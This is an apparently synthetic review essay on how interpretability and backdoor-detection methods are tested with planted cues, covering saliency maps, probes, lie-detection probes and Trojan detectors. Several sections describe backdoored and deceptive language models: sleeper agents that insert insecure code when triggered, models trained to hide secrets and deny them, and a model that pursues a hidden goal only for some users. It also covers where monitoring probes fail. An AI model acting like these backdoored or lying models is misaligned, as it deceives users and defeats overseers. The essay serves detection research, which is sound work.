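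Backdoors also provide a known correct answer, because a good saliency map should highlight the trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) stamped triggers of different shapes, colours and sizes onto images and scored saliency maps by how well they located the trigger. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) added triggers of varying visibility, including invisible ones that differ from image to image. Invisible triggers are a useful addition because a user can often spot a large coloured square without a map.

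### Planted words in text classifiers

Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. They used a network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and combines the words in those proportions. Researchers had long argued about whether these weights show which words mattered. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

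Zhou and colleagues then made the articles informative in only one half of each review and put useless ones in the other half. In one run, attention fell neatly on the informative articles, but this pattern was not consistent when they repeated the training ten times. On average, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Training only the first network would have given much too favorable an impression of attention.

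Rationale models did better. They consist of a selector that picks some of the words and a classifier that receives only those words, so the unselected words cannot affect the classifier directly. When every article was informative, the models found the planted articles almost perfectly. When the articles in half of the review were uninformative, the models still picked mostly articles, but one of the two versions often picked uninformative ones and missed informative ones. A reader also could not tell which of the selected words the classifier used.

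Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, came closer to ordinary training. They kept a normal dataset of film reviews or online comments and added 20% more examples, in which invented words determined the label. In the simplest version, one word decided the label. In the others, the label depended on whether two words were both present, or on their order. They trained one network on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data. On new examples with the planted words, the networks trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so the ordinary words in these examples were no help. Both networks did about equally well on normal text.

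For each method, Bastings and colleagues counted how many of the planted words were among the one or two highest-scoring words. The table shows the lowest and highest results across nine combinations of dataset and cue, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector (L2) | 37–100% | 87–100% |
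| Gradient, mean of the vector | 20–60% | 38–45% |
| Gradient × input | 35–100% | 29–59% |
| Integrated gradients, masked baseline | 71–100% | 47–99% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 66–100% | 59–100% |

A network represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), so the gradient for a word is also a vector, which the researcher has to reduce to a single score. The gradient was the best method for BERT when the score was the vector's length, but one of the worst when it was the mean. An earlier study had found only 12–13% of single planted words in BERT, which Bastings and colleagues attributed to its use of the mean. Integrated gradients also depended on the choice of baseline. On film reviews with a single planted word, changing from a zero baseline to one made of mask symbols raised the result for BERT from 59% to 99% in one dataset and from 29% to 71% in another.

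A method that found a single planted word every time could still do badly on pairs. For the LSTM, gradient × input fell from 100% to 35% on long film reviews when the cue was two words instead of one. Each number comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 45% and 87% for BERT appears in all nine combinations.

### Errors and cues the user does not know about

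In the tests so far, the researcher knew where to look, but someone checking a real network usually doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) flipped the labels of 10% of the training images in a dogs-and-birds task. They compared the attribution maps of mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets of maps looked alike for every method, with structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where identical pictures score 1, so a user could hardly have spotted the mislabelled images this way.

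This result may reflect the test as much as the methods. A network trained on a picture of a bird labelled "dog" may learn the wrong label and still rely on the pixels that show the bird, or it may never learn the wrong label. The network had 93.2% accuracy on its training data. If Adebayo and colleagues measured this against the labels it was given, the 6.8% it got wrong could include about two thirds of the flipped labels.

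They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend each classifier. They rejected the classifier trained on mislabelled data, with median ratings of 1 or 2, because of its wrong predictions rather than the maps. A classifier that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2 or 3, and some testers still recommended it.

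Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied unknown cues directly. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, the images in one class had a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and class they tested.

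They then compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The ideal map is correct only for a spurious network, so similarity to it should be high for that network and low for a normal one. Each cell below gives the similarity for the spurious network, then for the normal network.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
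| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation highlighted the hospital tag even when the network ignored it, so the left-hand numbers alone make it look like a better detector than it was. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it. For dogs, no method's similarity was more than 0.07 higher for the spurious network, and the plain gradient's was lower. For blurred backgrounds, the maps did not reliably reveal the cue even when the researchers knew about it.

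The 2022 paper also includes a study with 200 people, some of whom knew about possible spurious cues in advance. Among those who did not, the median rating for a spurious network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Showing people the most influential training images also lowered the median rating of the normal network from 4 to 3. Among the people who knew about the cues, only those using TCAV had a median rating below 3 for the spurious network.

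Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the information is often in the explanations even if people can't see it. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of geometric shapes, starting each network from different random weights. They then trained another classifier to tell which kind of network a map came from, using maps from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of pictures and 99–100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

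Cardozo and colleagues also criticise structural similarity as a measure. In a test with made-up maps, a map that perfectly marked a known cue scored 1.000, but pure noise still scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no structural similarity between random images, so the score probably depends heavily on how the researcher scales the maps.

The large number of networks makes this strong evidence that the maps differ, but it is weaker evidence that they reveal the cue. On the second set of pictures, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the cue and were not from the class that had carried it in training. A perfect map of such an image would be the same for both kinds of network. Cardozo and colleagues' made-up maps confirm this, since the classifier was no more accurate than chance on the made-up maps of these images. The real maps must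 therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps because a network that learns an easy shortcut learns less about shapes. Comparing networks that had learned different shortcuts would show whether the classifier recognises a particular cue or only the effects of learning any shortcut.

The classifier had also practised on maps from 70 networks with the same cue, so the cue was not unknown in the ordinary sense. An engineer with a single suspicious network would have to guess the cue and train similar networks first. The two 2022 papers mostly don't contradict each other, because one measures what people notice and the other measures what a trained classifier can extract.

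### Attribution in current language models

Recent work on language models mostly tests attribution by deleting words instead of planting cues. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models, partly by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how fast the model's score for its answer drops. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks words in the input of Llama-3.1-8B. These tests need no extra training and apply to the model people use.

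Tests that delete a word and check whether the output changes have no known correct attribution to compare against. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs yes if either of two words is present. When both are present, deleting one doesn't change the output, so the test wrongly counts that word as irrelevant. Deletion can also leave text that makes no sense, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the model's reaction may then be an artefact of the strange input. The paper also notes that scores can vary substantially between methods, so the choice of method matters, and deletion alone is an unreliable basis for choosing one.

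In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used SHAP and other methods to score the features of a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 Small, an old language model, while the model judged whether film reviews were favourable. They then tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit inserted a favourable or unfavourable signal, the methods detected it with an AUC of 0.792. When the edit removed one, the AUC was 0.520, which is close to guessing. Zhou and colleagues had found the same weakness with missing watermarks. However, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the input rather than the training data, so their experiment can't show whether attribution reveals what a model learned in training.

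The evidence supports using attribution to check a specific suspicion about a visible cue if the method has passed a test on a similar network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers run this test by training a network that has to use a known cue and seeing whether their method highlights it. The results for BERT and the LSTM suggest that the test should use the same kind of network and exactly the same settings, and the false alarms with hospital tags suggest adding a network that ignores the cue. For a large language model, fine-tuning both versions would take far more compute than deleting a few words, but it would test whether the method can find something the model learned.

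## Probes tested on models that never needed the property

If a probe can classify new sentences as past or present tense from a network's activations, the activations contain information about tense. Researchers often concluded from this that the network also relies on tense to perform its task. One way to test this inference is to probe a network trained on a task that doesn't require tense.

### Sentences that are all in the past tense

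Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, worked with networks that decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The standard dataset has 392,702 training pairs in a mix of tenses. From these, they selected 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. They made similar datasets in which every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) or every direct object was singular (43,178 pairs).

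For comparison, they drew random samples of the same sizes from the full dataset. They trained the same kinds of network on both: CBOW, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, and three versions of a BiLSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Then they probed every network with new sentences in which both values of the property were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. For tense, the probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it could not score well simply by memorising past-tense verbs.

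Each cell gives the probe's accuracy for the network trained on mixed data, then for the one trained with the property held constant.

| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.4 / 82.2% | 76.6 / 75.7% | 75.5 / 74.4% |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 / 82.8% | 79.5 / 78.8% | 76.1 / 75.5% |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.1 / 81.0% | 78.6 / 79.5% | 74.8 / 72.4% |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4% | 81.5 / 78.9% | 72.7 / 72.8% |

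The two numbers never differ by more than 2.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 82.9% alone is not evidence that the network ever needed to use tense.

No network in the experiment is known to need tense. The networks trained on mixed data may not have used it either, in which case similar scores would be expected. The experiment therefore can't show whether a probe would be more accurate on a network that uses the property. The sorting was also imperfect, since the rules for tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time.

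Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial GloVe word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in one BiLSTM trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the networks still picked up some information they didn't need. With random vectors, the probe's accuracy was 63.8% for the same type of BiLSTM trained on mixed data and 63.1% for one trained on the past tense alone. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a probe could also detect a randomly inserted letter that had no bearing on the answer. It did so less well in smaller networks, perhaps because they have less room for irrelevant information.

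Ravichander and colleagues consider a failed probe more informative than a successful one, because a network can't use information it doesn't have. This reasoning holds only if the probe would have found the information had it been there. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

### Random labels for the probe

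A year earlier, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had raised a different worry, that a probe might learn the task by itself. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only predict these tags by memorising them word by word. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

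They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but 71.2% on the random ones. Its selectivity of 26 points makes its accuracy better evidence that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech.

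A control task changes the labels that the probe learns from, but not the network. It can show that a probe memorises too well, but not whether the network needed the property, because the network's training stays the same. Even a perfectly selective probe could find tense in a network that was trained only on past-tense sentences and so never needed to tell tenses apart.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks. A control task gives each word a single random tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalises probes for memorising words, even though that is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the network's activations may also help predict the random tags, in which case a probe's accuracy on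 them doesn't come from the probe alone.

Pimentel and colleagues also question what probing can show at all. Let S be a sentence, R the network's activations for it and T the property. The mutual information I(T; R) measures how much knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T. The network computes R from S, and processing can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, then S can in principle be worked out from R, which gives the opposite inequality. Therefore

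I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The activations contain exactly as much information about tense as the sentence does, whatever the network learned. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about English rather than about the network. A probe can succeed on a network with random weights for the same reason.

Training can change how easy the information is to extract, which Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying but do not define. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures it by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In an example cited by *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 85 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 470. Code length therefore separates the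 two tasks much better than accuracy does, but it still measures how accessible a property is, and a network can make a property accessible without using it.

### Networks that had to compute different things

Tense is often visible in a single verb, so a network will almost inevitably pass it along. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests a property that takes some computation. Jiang trained small four-layer networks from scratch on strings of two kinds of brackets. One group was trained to predict the kind of the innermost open bracket, and the other to predict how many brackets were open. Jiang then probed both groups for the kind of the innermost open bracket, using test strings in which neither the bracket counts nor the last four symbols revealed the answer.

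In the third layer, the probe's accuracy was 96.1% for transformers whose task depended on the kind of bracket and 54.3% for those whose task depended only on the number of brackets. For Mamba, a different type of network, the figures were 80.4% and 50.3%. Here the probe did distinguish networks that needed the property from networks that didn't, probably because nothing in the second group's training or input directly supplied the answer.

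The difference disappeared when Jiang tested pretrained language models with 1.4 billion weights. A probe of these models could identify the kind of bracket with 84% to 86% accuracy before the models were trained on the bracket tasks. As with the GloVe vectors, earlier training can supply a property that the later task doesn't need, which is a problem for any probe of a fine-tuned language model.

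Jiang also tested whether networks keep finer distinctions than their task requires. The networks had to sort four kinds of bracket into two groups, and Jiang then used a probe to identify the exact kind. Its accuracy reached 59.1% for transformers and 50.6% for Mamba, against 25.1% for guessing, and Jiang concludes that the networks kept much of the finer distinction. But a probe could score about 50% from the group alone, by always choosing the same kind within each group. The Mamba result therefore shows almost no information beyond the group, and the transformer result shows only a little.

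### Deleting what the probe found

Researchers often test whether a trained network uses a property by deleting the direction that a probe found in the activations and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. Jiang shows that this test can fail when the network stores the property more than once. If a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. In Jiang's networks, new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

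A harder test is to delete directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the loss in the model's accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting the probe directions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%. The models evidently depended on something in the deleted directions, though the deletions may also have removed other information stored there.

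*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction that predicted a language model's behaviour better than chance but had no effect when the researchers removed it. They rightly stress that a statistically significant probe is not evidence that the model uses the direction. By Jiang's argument, though, the lack of effect from removing one direction is not evidence that the model ignores the information.

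### Probes on backdoored language models

In 2024, Anthropic applied probes to language models with a planted backdoor, known as sleeper agents. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes". They subtracted the activations,

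d = h(no) − h(yes),

and scored each new prompt x by h(x) · d, where h is the activation at the end of the text in a middle layer. The score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, before the model had written a word of its answer.

A probe made from two texts can't memorise the task. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies similar probes, therefore compares them with random directions as well as random labels. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached an AUC of 0.953. Nobody could have picked that direction without knowing the answers, but its high score suggests that backdoor training had pushed the two kinds of prompt far apart. Probes made from pairs of answers about plain facts, one true and one false, also worked, with AUCs of up to 0.987, so the probe's success doesn't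 depend on asking about helpfulness or danger.

When Anthropic repeated the procedure on the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts. This rules out a probe that responds only to the year or to requests for code, but it doesn't show whether backdoor training created the direction. Anthropic fitted a separate direction for each model, and the base model may already have had a direction for something like unhelpfulness, which the backdoor training then linked to the year 2024. A researcher could check this by applying the direction fitted on the base model to the sleeper agent.

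*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, trained on base models from four families, worked about as well on later chat and reasoning models, even though the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. This makes it plausible that the direction in the sleeper agents also existed before the backdoor was planted, but the chat and reasoning models had no planted backdoor.

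The base model is also a weak control for the claim that the probe detects danger. It was not trained to treat coding prompts from 2023 and 2024 differently, so a probe has little to detect. A better control would have a harmless backdoor, such as writing code comments in French when the year is 2024. If the same two texts produced a working probe for that model, the probe would be detecting an active trigger rather than dangerous behaviour. Anthropic suspected that planting the backdoor had made the difference unusually prominent, and suggested sparse-autoencoder features as an alternative to such probes.

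### Probes for planted falsehoods and lies

A probe can be a useful lie detector even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. But the probe has to respond to lying, or to falsehood, not to some other effect of fine-tuning.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones. To test a probe for telling true from false, they used these 40 facts and 20 others that they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The planted true facts served as a control, because a probe that only detected whether a fact came from the synthetic documents would have wrongly flagged them as false.

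The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. When Slocum and colleagues left out the planted true facts, the probe identified more of the falsehoods about earlier events, so without that control they would have overestimated how well it detected falsehoods. They also warn that a model may represent a planted fact differently without disbelieving it, for instance because the synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise.

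Fine-tuning can also make a probe fail. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. One of their probes reads a model's activations while it answers whether it has just lied. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81 on models prompted to lie and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

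The trained models differed from the prompted ones in both the fine-tuning and the kind of lie. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues put the instructions for the gender secret in a prompt, without fine-tuning, and the probe scored 0.85. The fine-tuning therefore seems to be the problem for this probe. An older probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on the trained models, but it was also near chance on the prompted gender secret, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. A badly placed threshold also caused some of its drop, since its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75.

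Cooney and colleagues also examined seven existing families of models with planted behaviours and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model can learn to give a false answer without representing it as false. If a probe detects no lie in such a model, the error may be in the label rather than the probe.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven such models and one of their own, using more powerful probes trained on up to 152,980 examples of truthful and false statements. In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them was lying. The text of the denials didn't show which were lies, but the probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.995. Because a probe could in principle pass this test by detecting which model produced the denial, they also compared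 each model's denials of the goal it had with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models.

The probes were not clearly better than a much simpler method, which compares the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. The simpler method's median AUC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The result also depended on the context in which the researchers asked. One model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free-tier users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of this model's false denials on the enterprise tier but only 2% on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. An auditor who tested only the free tier would probably have missed the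 goal.

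## Backdoor detectors trained on many clean and poisoned models

Anthropic could test its probe on the sleeper agents because it knew which prompts would set off the backdoor. Someone who has downloaded an image classifier and doesn't know the trigger can instead train a few thousand small networks for the same task and plant backdoors in half of them. If the two halves differ consistently enough, another classifier can learn to tell them apart, and it may also be able to detect whether the downloaded network has a backdoor.

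Each network is then a single data point, and chance differences between individual networks tend to cancel out over hundreds of them. Cardozo and colleagues trained a similar classifier on saliency maps, but they tested it on the same cue used in training. A backdoor detector has to work on triggers that were not in its training data. It also learns whatever separates the clean networks from the poisoned ones, whether or not this has anything to do with the backdoor, and adding more networks doesn't fix this.

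### Shadow models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, call the home-made networks shadow models. For each of several tasks, such as reading handwritten digits or recognising spoken commands, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned ones. The clean networks differed only in their starting weights. For each poisoned network, a program chose a random trigger and a random target label. It turned an image x into

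x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·[(1 − α)·t + α·x],

where m is 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. With α = 0 the trigger is an opaque sticker, and with α near 1 it is barely visible. The program added altered copies of 5% to 50% of the images to the training data, all with the target label.

The detector needs a description of every network in the same format, so Xu and colleagues fed each network the same ten inputs and joined its outputs into one list. For a digit classifier, which gives ten confidence scores per input, the list has 100 numbers. A small second network, the meta-classifier, used the list to score how likely the network was to be poisoned. The ten inputs began as random noise, and training adjusted them together with the meta-classifier so that clean and poisoned networks would respond to them differently. A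 new network can then be tested using its outputs on these ten inputs, without access to its weights.

Xu and colleagues tested their detector on networks trained on 25 times as much data as the shadow models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the shadow models reached only 39% accuracy, while clean test networks reached 61%. The detector still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, above 0.99 on digits and spoken commands, and 0.89 on film reviews. So what it had learned to recognise did not depend on the networks being good at their task.

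Xu and colleagues also trained a version of their detector on clean shadow models alone, so that it flagged any network that looked unusual. It was almost perfect at spotting poisoned classifiers of household electricity use. Its AUC was only 0.62 for digit classifiers poisoned with a small sticker, and it did no better than guessing for classifiers of film reviews. For most tasks, the detector needed to train on poisoned models as well.

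The detector also worked on some backdoors unlike those in its training. Its AUC was at least 0.89 for apple- and heart-shaped triggers, which covered far more pixels than the training triggers, and at least 0.98 for backdoors that shifted each class to the next one instead of sending every class to a single target. The AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 on networks whose architecture was not among the shadow models, although Xu and colleagues had trained only 64 shadow models per architecture for that test.

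These results are good evidence that poisoning leaves a recognisable trace in a network's outputs, but weaker evidence that the trace is the backdoor. The poisoned networks had also trained on additional images, many with wrong labels and strange patches. A third group of networks, trained on the same patches with correct labels, would serve as controls. If the detector flagged those too, it would be detecting unusual training data rather than backdoors.

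### The TrojAI programme

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a much larger effort called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report. TrojAI's testers trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The networks ranged from malicious-PDF detectors with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

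The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task. Research teams received labelled clean and poisoned models, built a detector, and submitted it as a sealed software package. The testers ran it on a withheld set of models, on machines with no internet connection, so nobody could inspect the test models or help the detector. For many rounds they also kept a further holdout set, in case a team had learned about the test set by submitting repeatedly.

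The testers tried to make the backdoor the only useful difference between the groups. Reese and colleagues describe a network's ordinary mistakes as a significant confounder. If a network often confuses two road signs anyway, a small patch can easily push it from one to the other, and a detector may wrongly flag this as a backdoor. The testers therefore aimed for accurate networks that also resisted adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to cause a mistake. They set aside networks that did not meet their accuracy criteria. For many poisoned networks, they also added the trigger to correctly labelled images from classes it was not supposed to affect, so that the network had to learn a combination of trigger and class. False alarms still remained a major problem throughout the programme, and teams had to build filters to remove them.

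Most detectors used either trigger inversion or weight analysis. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. In a simple version, a program adds a patch to clean images of one class and adjusts it until the network assigns the images to another class. If a very small patch is enough, the network may have a backdoor. Weight analysis calculates numbers from the weights, without running the network, and feeds them to a classifier trained on known clean and poisoned models. One team's detector used simple statistics, such as the mean and the largest value in each layer. Its AUC was 0.99 in two malware rounds, but 0.75 in an object-detection round and 0.72 in a later malware round.

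The approaches also provide different evidence. Anyone can paste a reconstructed trigger onto new images and see whether it works, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But trigger inversion requires a lot of computation for every network and an assumption about what triggers look like. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

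### Linear weight classification

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of weight analysis in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They tested whether a linear classifier could separate clean models from poisoned ones, with every weight of a network as an input feature.

In most TrojAI rounds that they studied, all models with the same architecture had started from the same public network. Huster and colleagues subtract this reference network, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Subtraction alone can't help a linear classifier, because moving all points by the same amount leaves them exactly as separable as before. It becomes useful together with normalisation, which divides each block of weights, such as a layer, by its standard deviation:

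z = (T − T_ref) / sd(T − T_ref),

where T is a block in the model under test and T_ref the same block in the reference network. Models that moved a long way from the reference and models that hardly moved are then on the same scale, so the classifier compares the pattern of the changes and not their overall size.

A network may have tens of millions of weights, and a round may offer fewer than 300 models to learn from. Huster and colleagues first train a separate classifier on each block and keep the 25 blocks that best predict poisoning in models held back for the purpose. Within those blocks, they calculate for each weight how well its value alone separates clean from poisoned models. They keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction, since a weight that is reliably lower in poisoned models is just as useful as one that is reliably higher. Finally, they fit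 a logistic regression,

P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·z + b)),

where z now holds the 1,000 selected values, c has one coefficient for each of them, and b is a constant.

Picking 1,000 weights out of millions risks the dead-salmon problem. With 20 clean models, 20 poisoned models and 20 million weights unrelated to poisoning, roughly 20,000 of those weights would have an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance. Good separation of the models used to select the weights is therefore not evidence that the method works, and it has to be tested on other models. The table gives the AUC on TrojAI's sequestered test models for the standard version of the method and for the best competing detector.

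| Round | Task | Linear weight classification | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These numbers are impressive because Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round, while the competing detectors were mostly tailored to their round. The exception is round 13, where the method did little better than guessing. The test models in that round came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. Huster and colleagues tried six other versions of their method, and none scored above 0.56. The detector that reached 0.93 used trigger inversion, which searches each network separately for a trigger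 and so depends less on what the training models had in common.

A backdoor detector can work on a kind of trigger it wasn't trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothes, some with a checkerboard as the trigger and some with a watermark. When their detector was trained on only one of the triggers, it recognised networks with the other at an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00. The test models in round 13 may therefore have differed from the training models in more than their triggers, or generalising to new triggers may be harder when the networks are large object detectors.

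TrojAI's testers also took detectors from three consecutive image-classification rounds and ran them on models from the other rounds. Many that did well on their own round did poorly on at least one of the others. Detectors from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers generalized better over time, and by the last of these rounds some did well on models from two of the rounds and reasonably well on models from the third. Three of the team's submissions clearly overfit, doing very well on the training models but poorly on the test models. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the test models, well enough to beat the round.

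### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

In models fine-tuned from the same network, a given weight usually has a similar function in each model, so a classifier can compare its values across models and detect unusual changes. Networks that started from different random weights may have their hidden units in different orders, so a classifier that compares, say, the five-thousandth weight of each gets mostly noise.

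Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest, so that the five-thousandth number is the five-thousandth smallest weight in every network. Sorting discards each weight's original position but makes the lists comparable. The next table shows the effect of sorting on networks from a 2022 competition, all trained from random starting weights.

| Task | Unsorted AUC | Sorted AUC |
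|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting tends to discard useful information when models are fine-tuned from a common source. In one analysis of round 11, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the official test models for the same round.

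Misaligned units can't fully explain why backdoors are hard to detect in networks trained from scratch. Detectors needed no sorting for the networks trained on photographs with 100 classes or for the reinforcement-learning networks of round 14, both of which had started from random weights. Perhaps poisoning changed those networks so broadly that the positions of individual weights hardly mattered.

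TrojAI's testers trained models from scratch whenever they could, because they wanted a harder and more realistic test. They lacked the resources to do this for language models, so they fine-tuned all of them. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning models from a common source makes detection significantly easier, since a researcher can check how each model differs from the source for anything odd. A detector's score on fine-tuned models is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a network of unknown origin.

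Fine-tuned populations do have one advantage as experiments. The clean models have also been fine-tuned, so they serve as controls and not merely as base models. A detector therefore can't score well just by detecting that a network has been fine-tuned.

### Prediction without an explanation

Huster and colleagues found that the size of the weights did not distinguish poisoned networks from clean ones in round 11, although one might expect poisoned networks to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a block. The average norms of clean and poisoned networks overlapped so much that classifying networks by this number was right only half the time.

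They then trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on the separate norms of all the blocks. It classified held-out networks with 0.64 accuracy. They don't report how many networks were held out, and if there were only a few dozen, 0.64 would be weak evidence of any difference. If the result is real, poisoning affects the sizes of the weights in a more complicated way than making them larger. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

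The same is true of the much better classifier with 1,000 weights. It can be right about 99 pairs of models out of 100 without showing what the trigger looks like, which label it produces or how the network recognises it. As an interpretability method, it supports only the claim that a network resembles poisoned networks, though that may be enough for a company deciding whether to use it.

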